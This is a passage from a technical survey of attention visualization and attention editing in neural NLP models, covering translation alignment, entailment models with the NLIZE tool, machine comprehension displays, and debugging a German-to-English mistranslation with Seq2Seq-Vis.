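*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) reports that altering attention weights does far more damage in translation and in tasks that compare two sentences than in classifying single texts.

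The effect of an edit is harder to predict in a Transformer, where each layer has several heads, each with its own table of weights. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, edited one head at a time and tested whether the model still preferred the right pronoun. To give source token $j$ a weight of exactly $C$, their method replaces its score before the softmax with

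$$\tilde{e}_{j} = \log\left(\frac{C}{1-C} \sum_{k \neq j} \exp(e_{k})\right)$$

The other scores stay as they were, so the other tokens share the remaining weight in the same proportions as before.

In a small English-to-German model, the attention head that responded most to editing linked the pronoun to the noun it stood for within the German text. Setting the weight of that link to 0.99 raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, and setting it to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10. Several of the heads that linked the German pronoun to the English one had large weights, but only two responded to editing. A thick line from one of the others would therefore have been little help in explaining how the model picked the pronoun.

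Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, found the same in language models. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the best edits raised pronoun accuracy from 83% to about 86%. Another head gave the source pronoun a large weight, yet accuracy barely changed when the researchers set that weight to values from 0.01 to 0.99. They suspect that other heads do the same job. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) uses edits of this kind, called attention steering, to make models follow instructions more closely.

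### Lines drawn before the word is chosen

The English-to-Korean weights were sometimes hard to interpret even when the translation was fine. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the order of computation. The decoder computes the attention weights for each position before picking the word there, so the lines would be the same whichever word it picked.

*Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention* (2016) had already noted that a standard model can't use the target word to find the matching source word. Lee and colleagues also concluded that when several continuations are plausible, the weights may look like a mixture of the alignments of several possible translations. (A word alignment is a set of links between corresponding source and target words.) The Korean translation of the sentence about the bass player can start with "베이스" ("bass") or "그" ("he"), and the model gave both a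 high probability. Before it wrote the first word, the source words "bass" and "he" had weights of 0.14 and 0.07.

One way to make the idea precise is to let $\alpha^{(y)}_j$ be the weight that source token $j$ would get if the model already knew that the next word was $y$. A perfect mixture would then be

$$\alpha_j = \sum_y p(y)\, \alpha^{(y)}_j$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of each possible word. Nothing in the model's formulas enforces this equation, but training gives the weights a reason to behave roughly this way, because the summary has to support every word that might reasonably come next.

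The weights on "bass" and "he" are weak evidence for a mixture. The English sentence has 16 words and punctuation marks, so if each is one token, an even spread would give each about 0.06. The weight on "he" is barely above that, and 79% of the total falls on the other tokens.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, make a stronger case that doesn't depend on particular attention weights. Two translations of the same sentence can be identical up to some point and then continue with words that correspond to different source words. The model's attention weights at that point are the same for both translations, so they can't match the correct link in each.

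This matters less when the next word is more predictable, because a model that is nearly certain of the word has only one likely alignment and nothing to mix. The problem is worse when researchers make a model process a translation that someone else wrote. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020) points out that attention becomes unreliable when the model didn't expect the given word.

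### Finding weights that suit the chosen word

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to fix the output word first and then search for the attention weights that make it most probable. For an output word $y$, the tool looks for

$$\max_{w} \; \log p(y \mid w) \quad \text{with} \quad w_j \geq 0 \;\text{ and }\; \sum_j w_j = 1$$

The software behind the tool could only do gradient descent without constraints, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in whichever direction improves the result. Adjusting the weights directly could make them negative or change their sum, so the tool adjusts the scores that go into the softmax, which always outputs valid weights. Each score starts at the logarithm of the model's own weight, so the search begins from the model's original weights.

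In the invented example, suppose the user fixes "timbre" as the output word. With a step size of 1, the search proceeds like this:

| Steps taken | Weight on "tone" | Weight on "distinctive" | Probability of "timbre" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Limit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The probability keeps rising until "distinctive" has practically all the weight. A drawing of the result would have one thick line, but the search produces that line, and how much it dominates depends partly on how many steps the user allows. The model translated with weights of 0.80 and 0.20. The adjusted weights show only which source token would best support "timbre" if the weights could be chosen afterwards.

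Lee and colleagues show the attention graph for one English-to-Korean translation before and after adjusting the weights for every word, and they describe the second graph as clearer and easier to interpret. They don't compare it with links drawn by people.

Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, did make that comparison, using a similar search. They added an extra attention layer to a Transformer and adjusted its weights in three steps to suit each given target word. They measured alignment error rate, which is 0% when the links exactly match those made by people. For German and English, the search lowered the error from 27.1% to 21.2%.

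However, the search needed a good starting point. When Zenkel and colleagues began with random weights instead of the model's own, the error was 61.3%, and different random starts led to different links. This suggests that many sets of weights can make the same word probable, and that most of them are meaningless as alignments. Much of the improved picture's accuracy therefore comes from the weights the model had computed without access to the word.

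Optimising attention for a known word can also go wrong. Peter, Nix and Ney (2017), in *Generating Alignments using Target Foresight in Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, supplied the target word to the attention mechanism during training, hoping to improve alignments. Instead, the network learned to encode the word in the attention weights so that the decoder could recover it. Freezing the encoder and decoder before this training reduced the alignment error only from 38.1% to 33.9%.

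Chen and colleagues took the chosen word into account without altering any weights. They read the weights one step later, when the decoder has received that word as input and is about to write the next one. This lowered the alignment error by 7.0 to 10.2 percentage points across three language pairs, compared with the usual reading. However, in a drawing made this way, each word's lines show the weights that the model used to write the following word.

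## Lines between premise and hypothesis in entailment models

Unlike a translation model, a model for natural language inference has both sentences before it computes any attention weights. It reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NLIZE*, illustrate the task with the premise "A boy ate an apple":

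| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A kid ate fruit. | Entailment | Boys are kids and apples are fruit. |
| A boy ate a banana. | Contradiction | If both sentences describe the same snack, only one can be true. |
| A boy ate a Fuji apple. | Neutral | The apple could be of any variety. |

The order of the sentences matters. "A kid ate fruit" doesn't entail "A boy ate an apple".

Most of the models in this section were trained on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes how crowdworkers received an image caption as the premise and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels.

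Early pictures of attention in entailment models were heatmaps. *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel et al., 2015) presents a model that reads the premise first, then computes attention weights over it for each word of the hypothesis. The weights matched "garbage can" with "trashcan", and "snow" with "outside". When the sentences were unrelated, the weights fell on function words. The researchers picked these examples by hand from small random samples, and warned that the weights need careful interpretation because the classifier receives a second vector that doesn't depend on attention alone.

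### The decomposable attention model

In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) built their model around alignment. Their example is a long sentence about Bob, who cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning. Matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake" is enough to show that the sentence entails "Bob is awake", and matching "thunder and lightning" with "sunny" is enough to show that it contradicts "It is sunny outside".

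Let $a_i$ be the vector of premise word $i$ and $b_j$ the vector of hypothesis word $j$. The model first scores every pair of words:

$$e_{ij} = F(a_i) \cdot F(b_j)$$

$F$ is a small neural network, the same for both sentences, and the dot stands for the dot product. The model then applies softmax to these scores twice, once across the hypothesis and once across the premise:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})} \qquad \beta_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{kj})}$$

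The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ of each premise word sum to 1, and so do the weights $\beta_{ij}$ of each hypothesis word. With them, the model builds a summary of the other sentence for every word:

$$\tilde{b}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} b_j \qquad \tilde{a}_j = \sum_i \beta_{ij} a_i$$

A second network, $G$, compares each word with its summary, and the model adds up the results for each sentence:

$$v = \sum_i G([a_i, \tilde{b}_i]) \qquad u = \sum_j G([b_j, \tilde{a}_j])$$

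The square brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end. Finally, a third network, $H$, takes $v$ and $u$ and returns a score for each label, and the model predicts the label with the highest score.

One table of scores therefore produces two sets of attention weights, and a single drawing can show only one of them. Suppose the premise contains "boy", "girl" and "play", the hypothesis contains "kids" and "play", and the scores are these invented ones:

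| Premise word and hypothesis word | Score | Weight when the premise word attends | Weight when the hypothesis word attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy, kids | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| boy, play | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| girl, kids | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| girl, play | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| play, kids | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| play, play | 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

If the premise words attend, "boy" and "girl" each have a thick line to "kids". If the hypothesis words attend, "kids" splits its weight between the two, so each line is half as thick. The choice also affects what a reader can notice, because a hypothesis word with no support in the premise can appear without lines only when the premise words attend.

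Parikh and colleagues reached 86.3% accuracy on SNLI with 382,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors. An earlier model with the same accuracy had 3.4 million.

The basic version ignores word order. This makes its lines easier to interpret than those of a translation model, because each vector represents one word and holds no information about its neighbours. Ignoring word order also causes errors, such as judging that "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" follows from "The horses pull the carriage, holding people and a dog, through the rain". Parikh and colleagues also describe a version that uses attention within each sentence to take some word order into account. It reached 86.8%, but made the same mistake.

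McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested this weakness systematically in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They generated pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Where the premise didn't entail the hypothesis, the decomposable attention model was right almost 0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three other models, including the Transformer BERT, mostly did badly too. The training data, a more varied collection than SNLI, had encouraged the shortcut, because full word overlap went with entailment in 2,158 examples and with non-entailment in only 261.

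### Similar lines for different labels

A line in an entailment model connects two words that the model compares. It doesn't show the result of the comparison, so the line from "sunny" to "thunder" can be as thick as the one from "awake" to "sleep".

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, demonstrated this with the premise "A kid is playing in the garden". They paired it with three hypotheses, in which a kid is taking a nap in the garden (contradiction), having fun in the garden with her family (neutral) or having fun in the garden (entailment). Their model, ESIM, aligns words much as the decomposable attention model does, but it also processes the words of each sentence in order before and after the alignment. It labelled all three pairs correctly, and the three heatmaps looked fairly similar.

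Ghaeini and colleagues then measured how strongly the score $S(y)$ of the predicted label reacts to a small change in each word pair's score:

$$\text{saliency}_{ij} = \left| \frac{\partial S(y)}{\partial e_{ij}} \right|$$

These pictures did differ. For the contradiction, the pairs that mattered most included "is playing" with "taking a nap". For the neutral hypothesis, the pair that mattered most was "kid" with "her family".

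In another test, the hypothesis was "A man ordered a book", and the premise named either John or Mary as the buyer. A small version of ESIM called both pairs neutral, while a larger version correctly chose entailment for John and contradiction for Mary. The two models' attention weights were again similar, but only the larger model's decision depended heavily on the link between the name and "man". These are only a few chosen examples, but they show that the difference between a right and a wrong decision may not be visible in a drawing of the weights.

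Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, compared attention with the words that people highlighted to explain SNLI labels. Their model gives each word one weight, based on its similarity to a vector for the whole other sentence, so it produces shaded words rather than lines. On entailment pairs, the weights matched the highlights only loosely, and much of the weight fell on determiners and punctuation. A simple formula that scores each word by its similarity to the other sentence's words did better, with a correlation of 0.52. Some mismatch was inevitable because the annotators were told to focus on the less obvious words rather than those both sentences share.

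### NLIZE

Liu and colleagues built NLIZE (pronounced "analyze") to let researchers change a sentence, an attention weight or a label and see how the rest of the model responds. They worked on it with two language-processing experts, meeting weekly for about seven months. *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents the same components as a Python library that other researchers can connect to their own models. Both papers use the decomposable attention model for entailment.

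The tool draws the weights as lines and as a grid side by side, and highlighting a link in one view highlights it in the other. The grid has a row for each premise word and shows only the weights from premise words to hypothesis words. In the line drawing, each word is in a box whose shade of blue shows the total weight of its lines. Every premise word has a total of 1, so only the hypothesis words can differ in shade.

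Long sentences produce too many lines, so NLIZE lets the user shorten them with a dependency tree, which attaches each word to the word it modifies. In "a large pile of snow", for instance, "large" is attached to "pile". The user can trim outlying branches and keep the core of the sentence. Because this removes words by grammatical role rather than attention weight, a trimmed word may have had a thick line.

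To edit a weight, the user clicks a cell in the grid and moves a slider. The tool rescales the other weights in that row so that the row still sums to 1. It can also show the difference between the old and new weights.

NLIZE shows predictions as points in a triangle with one corner per label. If the corners are at $C_N$, $C_C$ and $C_E$ and the model gives the labels the probabilities $p_N$, $p_C$ and $p_E$, the point is at

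$$p_N C_N + p_C C_C + p_E C_E$$

A prediction of 100% neutral is at the neutral corner. An even split between neutral and entailment is halfway between those two corners, and three equal probabilities put the point in the centre.

The triangle helps users check how stable a prediction is. NLIZE replaces one noun or verb at a time, in either sentence, with a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database. A large yellow circle marks the original prediction, and small grey circles mark the predictions for the altered pairs. If 80 of 100 altered pairs keep the original label, the stability is 0.8.

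Liu and colleagues ran this test on about 10,000 pairs and found that correct entailment predictions behaved very differently from the others. Part of the reason is that a synonym can easily break entailment. If it is narrower than the word it replaces in the hypothesis, the premise may no longer entail the hypothesis, and the model is right to change its answer. WordNet's synonyms also include rare words and odd senses. The library therefore has a second method, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back.

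### Two greens, a heap of snow and a stray line

The clearest case for editing attention comes from the premise "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the hypothesis "A woman is drinking green tea". The correct label is neutral, but the model predicted entailment. A line joined the two occurrences of "green", although one describes a jacket and the other tea. When the user set the attention weight for this line to zero, the label changed to neutral.

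The line is unsurprising because $F$ is the same for both sentences, so the score of a word with itself is the squared length of a vector, which can't be negative. The score doesn't depend on what "green" describes. If the premise were "A woman in a jacket is drinking green tea", entailment would be the correct label. But that sentence has the same words as the original premise, so the basic model has to give both the same label and will get one of them wrong. The user could fix the prediction by hand only because they knew which noun "green" belonged to. Liu and colleagues suggest also using grammatical structure when computing attention, which would give the model this information.

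The second case started with a synonym test. The premise describes a very young child who "makes a snowball in a large pile of snow", and the hypothesis repeats it almost word for word. When NLIZE replaced "pile" with "heap" in the hypothesis, the model's prediction changed to neutral. In the drawing, "pile" and "heap" were poorly aligned. The user strengthened the link between them, but the prediction moved only to the boundary between neutral and entailment.

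Liu and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't treat a heap of snow and a pile of snow as the same thing because of its word vectors or encoder. This fits the formulas, since attention determines which words $G$ compares, but not whether $G$ treats them as equivalent. Another possible reason is that the edit changed only the weights shown in the grid, in which case the model still compared "heap" with the same mixture of premise words as before.

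In the third case, the premise is "A couple is taking a break from bicycling" and the hypothesis is "sisters sit next to their bikes". The model aligned "taking" with "next", which makes no sense, but still gave the correct label, neutral. "Taking" has no good counterpart in the hypothesis, but its weights have to sum to 1, so some line had to appear. The correct label may have come from other words, such as "sisters", or even from the hypothesis alone, because $G$ receives each word as well as its summary. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a simple model can predict SNLI labels well from words in the hypothesis.

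These cases show that correcting a line can fix a prediction, partly fix it or be unnecessary, but they don't show how common each outcome is. Li and Srikumar, who had both worked on NLIZE, tested a general version of the "heap" repair in *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic* (2019). They took a variant of the decomposable attention model that does read words in order, and raised the score of every pair of content words that ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, lists as related. With most sizes of training set they added 8 to the score, which multiplies the ratio of a related word's weight to an unrelated word's by about 3,000.

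Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.9% with 1% of the SNLI training data, and from 78.9% to 80.1% with 10%. With all the data and a smaller boost of 4, it was 86.9%, compared with 87.1% for the unchanged model. A more cautious rule, which strengthened a link only if the model already favoured it, also gave 87.1%. Better alignments therefore helped when the model had seen few examples, but brought no average gain when it was fully trained.

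Li and Srikumar also tried a rule against predicting entailment when content words of the hypothesis have no match in the premise, but they found many counterexamples in the data. So a hypothesis word without lines doesn't prove that the premise fails to entail the hypothesis.

### Changing the label and working backwards

NLIZE can also start from the answer. The user drags a wrong prediction to the correct label, and the tool looks for a small change to the model's parameters that produces it:

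$$\min_{W'} \; C\,J(W') + \lVert W' - W_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $W_0$ stands for the original parameters and $W'$ for the new ones. $J$ measures how far the prediction is from the label the user chose, and the second term penalises large changes. A higher $C$ puts more emphasis on reaching the label and less on staying close to the original model. The search uses gradient descent, so it finds a good solution but not necessarily the smallest possible change.

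Liu and colleagues divide the model into an encoder (which adjusts the word vectors), an attention stage and a classifier. The user can allow or block changes in each stage, which gives seven combinations that allow changes in at least one. They tried all seven on a pair that the model had wrongly labelled entailment instead of neutral. Six moved the prediction close to the neutral corner, but changing only the attention stage did not correct the label.

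The experts' preliminary interpretation was that attention combines the meanings of words but doesn't create new ones, and that the final prediction therefore depends mainly on the encoder and the classifier. The formulas give this some support because, whatever the attention parameters, each summary is a weighted average of the same word vectors. The encoder can change the vectors, and the classifier can change how it classifies them.

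However, the comparison is uneven. A classifier's last layer normally adds a constant to each label's score, so it could raise the score for neutral on every pair without using the words. Success there is therefore weak evidence of what went wrong. The attention stage has no such shortcut, and it might have succeeded with a higher $C$ or more steps.

The experiment shows that, for one pair and one group of settings, changing the attention parameters was not enough. It doesn't show that attention rarely determines the label, and the "green" case is a counterexample. In that case, though, the user changed one weight for one pair of sentences, whereas a change to $F$ affects the weights in every sentence. At the accuracy Parikh and colleagues report, the model would get about 1,400 of 10,000 pairs wrong. A much better test would repeat the search on all of those pairs and count how many correct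 predictions each change spoils.

### Trials with users

Liu and colleagues asked two groups for feedback. The first group, three doctoral students and a postdoc who research visualization, watched a demonstration together. They found it hard to tell the types of prediction apart or see which label was correct, and they wanted legends. Liu and colleagues fixed these problems before the second group gave feedback.

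The second group was five doctoral students in language processing. Each had an individual session with a demonstration and 30 minutes to experiment. Most could read both the lines and the grid immediately because they knew such pictures from research papers. They typically entered two similar sentences, changed a word or negated the hypothesis, and looked at the attention and the prediction again.

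One student found an example with a wrong alignment but a correct label, as in the "taking" and "next" case. He found another where both were wrong, and correcting the alignment didn't fix the label. Others wanted to compare several examples at once or see more detail about the parameter changes. Students who didn't work on entailment found the full set of views difficult at first, and some said the tool gave too little guidance to anyone who didn't know the model well.

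All five found the tool convenient for trying out ideas. But they had no set tasks, and nobody compared the tool with ordinary scripts, so the sessions don't show whether it leads to more or better discoveries.

### A question and a whole paragraph

Line drawings work less well when one text is much longer than the other. In machine comprehension, a model answers a question by marking a passage in a paragraph. For a paragraph of 150 tokens and a question of 12, a full drawing has 1,800 lines and 737,550 crossings, and trimming the sentences doesn't help enough. Lines from the whole paragraph also converge on the few words of the question.

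Liu and colleagues' library replaces the lines with coloured bars. Each bar represents one sentence of the paragraph and is divided into blocks, one for each word. Their demonstration uses BiDAF, which computes attention in both directions between the question and the paragraph. Its question-to-paragraph attention gives each paragraph word a single weight, which sets the colour of that word's block. When the user clicks a bar, a grid shows the weights between that sentence and the question.

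These weights can be tiny when they are spread over a whole paragraph, so the tool rescales them to fill the colour scale, with the smallest becoming 0 and the largest becoming 1. If the weights in a paragraph range from 0.001 to 0.02, a word with a weight of 0.02 gets the strongest colour. Colours can therefore be compared only within a paragraph.

The question in the demonstration includes "how many", and the model correctly links "many" to "Two" in the sentence with the answer. It also links "many" to the "9" in "Falcon 9", the name of a rocket, which could cause errors elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues removed the word "partial" from the question, the model's answer changed to "No", which had been its second most probable answer to the original question. They consider "No" correct for the new wording.

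*Interactive Attention Model Explorer for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the lines but compresses the paragraph into a single row of small cells, with the full text printed separately so that it stays readable. Each cell's colour shows the highest weight between that word and any question word. A line appears only if the weight exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, and it is orange if the two words are identical. If the weights of each attending word sum to 1, a threshold of 0.5 leaves at most one line per attending word. Users can hide the lines of uninformative words such as "was", or point at one question word to see only its links.

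They used BiDAF too, and described one wrong answer where the lines formed two clusters, both far from the correct passage. A user who saw this could suspect the answer was wrong without knowing the right one.

Dong and colleagues showed students four designs in random order and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. One of the designs, the text heatmap, shades the words of the running text. The mean ratings were:

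| Criterion | Text heatmap | Grid | Ordinary lines | Compressed row with lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 2.74 | 2.09 | 3.39 | 3.88 |
| Overview | 2.30 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 4.09 |
| Alignment | 1.57 | 1.28 | 2.93 | 3.26 |

The new design's lead over the runner-up was statistically significant for readability and overview, but not for alignment. The paper reports 61 participants, but its average ratings aren't possible with 61 whole-number ratings, though they are with 69. The students also rated each design right after a demonstration, without having to use it to find anything. Dong and colleagues add that texts much longer than a paragraph would make the cells too small to point at, and propose grouping words and collapsing the less relevant ones.

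## Debugging a mistranslation with Seq2Seq-Vis

When an old rule-based translation program made a mistake, its developers could find the rule responsible and change it. Hendrik Strobelt of IBM Research compared this to looking something up in a phone book, in VentureBeat's *IBM, Harvard develop tool to tackle black box problem in AI translation*. Neural models have no such rules to look up, so Strobelt and other researchers at IBM and Harvard built Seq2Seq-Vis. It shows every stage of a translation on one screen so that developers can work out which stage went wrong. They use the attention lines to decide whether attention caused the error or whether they should look elsewhere.

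### Five stages and three kinds of error

*Seq2Seq-Vis* divides the work of a translation model into five stages. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS*, sort the errors that can arise in them into three kinds:

| Stage | What the model does | What the tool shows | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Turns each source word into a vector that reflects its context | Training examples with similar vectors | Representation |
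| Decode | Turns the target words written so far into a vector | Training examples with similar vectors | Representation |
| Attend | Compares the decoder's vector with each source word's vector and computes the weights | Lines between source and target words | Alignment |
| Predict | Gives every possible next word a probability | Bars for the most probable words | Decoding |
| Search | Keeps the few most probable partial translations | A tree of those translations | Decoding |

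In a representation error, the encoder or decoder misrepresents a word in its context. In an alignment error, attention focuses on the wrong word. In a decoding error, either the model gives the possible next words the wrong probabilities or the beam search misses the right translation.

People can't interpret a vector by reading it, so the tool compares it with stored vectors from 50,000 training sentences. It lists the sentences with the 20 closest vectors, called the neighbours, and marks the matching word in each sentence in red. The user can shift the mark one word forward to see what came next. A map beside the list places similar vectors close together.

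The developers admit that the stages are hard to separate, but argue that the division still makes sense because the encoder and decoder each deal mainly with one language, while attention links the two.

### The attention panel

The attention panel shows the source words in blue and the target words in yellow, joined by lines whose width depends on the attention weight. When the user points at a word, related items turn red in every part of the tool.

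To reduce clutter, the tool leaves out the lines in the lower quartile of each target word's attention distribution. This could mean the weakest quarter of the lines, or the weakest lines that together hold up to a quarter of the weight. In the "Obama" example, "welcomes" has seven lines. Removing a quarter of them would leave five or six, while removing up to a quarter of the weight would leave only two, to "empfängt" (0.74) and to the end mark (0.21).

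On either reading, the tool prunes each target word's lines separately, so every target word keeps its strongest line. A fixed cutoff of 0.25, by contrast, could remove all the lines of a target word whose attention is scattered. The tool's pruning still leaves a source word with no lines if it is not among the stronger links for any target word.

### The missing "dunkel"

The developers' main example comes from a German-to-English model they trained on a small collection of translated talks. The source sentence is "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", which means "The longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets". The model translated this as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", which is grammatical but leaves out "dunkel" ("dark").

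To find out why, the developer first checks the encoder. Most of the vectors closest to the one for "dunkel" belong to forms of the same word in similar uses. If the encoder had encoded "dunkel" wrongly, they would probably belong to unrelated words. A few odd neighbours, such as "db", may point to flaws in the training data, but overall the encoder seems to have worked well.

The decoder could also be at fault if its state after "gets" made "dark" unlikely to come next. The states at "gets" and "streets" are close together on the map and share neighbours. When the developer shifts the mark one word forward, the training sentences continue with "dark", "darker" or "darkness". "Dark" would therefore have fitted after either word, so the developers consider a decoder error unlikely.

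Next, the developer checks the attention lines. At the step after "gets", a very thick line leads to "dunkel". The model was attending to the right source word when it should have written "dark", so the developer rejects an alignment error "with high probability".

In the list of predictions for that step, "to" ranks first and "dark" is barely behind it. Beam search is meant partly for close calls like this one, because it can follow several options and drop the worse ones later. But the search tree has no branch with "dark", so the developers conclude that the search was too narrow.

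Finally, the developer clicks "dark" in the list of predictions, which forces the model to use that word and continue from there. The model now produces the correct translation.

It may seem odd that the search dropped a word that was almost tied for first place. However, beam search ranks whole partial translations, not just the next word. Suppose that it keeps three of them, and that the best continuations have these invented probabilities:

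| Partial translation | Probability so far | Next word | Probability of next word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.30 | its best word | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| Version B | 0.25 | its best word | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| "... when it gets" | 0.20 | "to" | 0.32 | 0.064 |
| "... when it gets" | 0.20 | "dark" | 0.30 | 0.060 |

The search keeps the top three and discards "dark", although "to" was ahead by only two percentage points. If the search kept four, it would retain "dark" and could still choose it if the words after it were more probable than those after "to".

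### What the developer saw and what the developer changed

Only the last step changed anything in the model's run. The earlier steps were observations, some of which need more interpretation than others. The bars show the probabilities that the model computed. The tree shows the candidates that the search kept, and anyone can check that "dark" is not among them.

The neighbours and the attention line are less direct evidence. A developer who relies on them has to assume that a vector with sensible neighbours holds the information the decoder needs, and that a thick line means attention worked correctly. Strobelt and colleagues call inspecting the line a "graphical test" and forcing the word a "what-if" test.

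Forcing "dark" showed that the model could finish the sentence correctly once it had that word. This wasn't guaranteed, because a forced word can change the rest of the output a lot. In another of the developers' examples, a model summarised a sentence about a Russian minister who called for a joint front against terrorism. Changing "for" to "on" made the model insert "on world leaders", which kept the summary grammatical. The summaries ranged from five to thirteen words, depending on which word the user picked.

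However, the test doesn't prove that the search was at fault. The search is at fault only if the correct translation also has a higher total score than the wrong one. Otherwise, a wider search would find the correct translation and still reject it. The developers write that "dark" leads to a more probable sentence overall and that a wider beam would probably have included it, but they give no scores for the two sentences and report no run with a wider beam.

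If the model gave the wrong sentence a higher probability than the right one, the fault would be in the prediction stage. The diagnosis of a decoding error would still hold, since it covers both faults, but the remedy would be different. A developer can widen a search without changing the model, whereas correcting wrong probabilities usually takes more training or better data.

The procedure finds the faulty stage by elimination, which is most reliable when a single stage is clearly broken. A near-tie between "to" and "dark" could come from small errors in several stages. The encoder, the decoder and attention would then all appear to work correctly, as they did here.

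### How far a thick line can clear attention

The thick line is good evidence against an alignment error in the sense of Strobelt and colleagues, because attention focused on the right source word, "dunkel". But the developer could conclude this only by knowing that the right translation was "dark". The decoder computed the weights before it picked a word, and it then picked "to", which doesn't translate "dunkel". Someone who compared the line with the actual output would have called it a bad alignment.

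The line is much weaker evidence that attention played no part in the error. With two words almost tied, a small change in the weights could have reversed their order. Suppose that the vector at "dunkel" favours "dark" over "to" by 3 points, that the vectors of the other source words favour "to" by 2 points, and that the words already written favour "to" by another 2.1. If "dunkel" has a weight of $w$, the lead of "dark" over "to" is

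$$3w - 2(1 - w) - 2.1$$

At a weight of 0.80, "dark" trails "to" by 0.1, but at 0.85 it leads by 0.15. Both weights would appear as a thick line, so no reader could tell from the drawing which one was enough for "dark" to win.

The tool lets users change attention weights, so the developer could have tested this by giving "dunkel" more weight. If "to" had stayed ahead even with all the weight on "dunkel", there would have been much stronger evidence that attention did not cause the error. The Seq2Seq-Vis paper reports no such edit for this sentence. The edit might well have left "to" in place, since Moradi and colleagues found that function words such as "to" often stay the same when the weights change. The model may have relied more on the common English phrase "gets to" than on anything in the German sentence.

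A correct line can also lead to a vector that contains little useful information. In another example, the developers translated an English sentence containing the word "seq2seq" into German. Attention linked the word correctly, but it was not in the model's vocabulary, and the neighbours of its vector were other unknown words. Together, the line and the neighbours show that attention found the right position but the encoder had captured little about the word.

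The "dunkel" case also shows that looking for faint lines can miss omissions. In NMTVis, Munz and colleagues treat missing attention as a possible sign that a model skipped something. In one of their examples, an older type of model left the end of a sentence untranslated, and the weights there were close to zero. But here the model dropped "dunkel" even though the word had a thick line. A user who looked only for source words without lines would have missed the omission, and a coverage score probably would have too.

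### Dates, and changing the weights by hand

The developers also tried the tool on a simple model that converts dates like "March 25, 2000" to "2000-03-25". People who build models often use such tasks to check that a model works, because every input has only one right answer.

The Seq2Seq-Vis paper compares "March 21, 2000" with "May 21, 2000". While writing the month, the model attended to the letters "r" and "c" in "March" and to "y" in "May". It couldn't use "M" and "a" to tell the months apart because both names share them. The neighbours of the vector for "a" in "May" were split almost equally between examples of "May" and "March", so that vector apparently didn't yet distinguish the two months. On the map, the paths of the two inputs ran close together, separated around "r" and "c", and then came together again.

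This example supports the lines better than the "dunkel" case does, because they can be checked against a known difference between the inputs. The two inputs differ only in "rch" and "y", so the difference between month 3 and month 5 has to come from those letters, and the lines lead to them. The lines don't show whether the model also needed the "h", or whether "r" alone would have been enough.

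Users can also overwrite the model's attention. In one example, the date model split its attention between an 8 and a 9 while converting the last digits of a year. The user switches to attention mode, selects the output position and clicks the input character that should get more weight. Each further click adds more weight. When the user applies the change, the new weights replace the model's own at that position.

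This follows the NAVER tool's approach, with clicks instead of a slider. Seq2Seq-Vis then overlays the original result in green and the new one in violet, so the user can compare the attention lines, predictions and decoder states.

### A verb at the end and a repeated city

For a more realistic case, the developers used a German-to-English model trained on nearly four million sentence pairs. One source sentence has its subject, "er" ("he"), near the start of a clause and its verb, "gesprochen" ("spoken"), at the end. English needs the verb straight after the subject. The lines for "he" led to "er", as expected, but also to later words, including "gesprochen".

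The translation was good, so these extra lines were not a sign of an error. The developers interpret them as the model looking ahead to the next word, which other researchers had noticed before. The decoder's states support this interpretation, since "he" and "spoke" are close together on the map. In the training sentences most similar to this one at "he", the next word is also often a form of "speak".

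Part of the effect may come from the labels. In the developers' notation, the decoder's state after a word determines the attention for choosing the next word. If the panel attaches those weights to "he", the line to "gesprochen" belongs to the choice of "spoke" and is a correct link drawn one word early. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who treated every line to an unexpected word as an alignment error would have reported an error in a correct translation.

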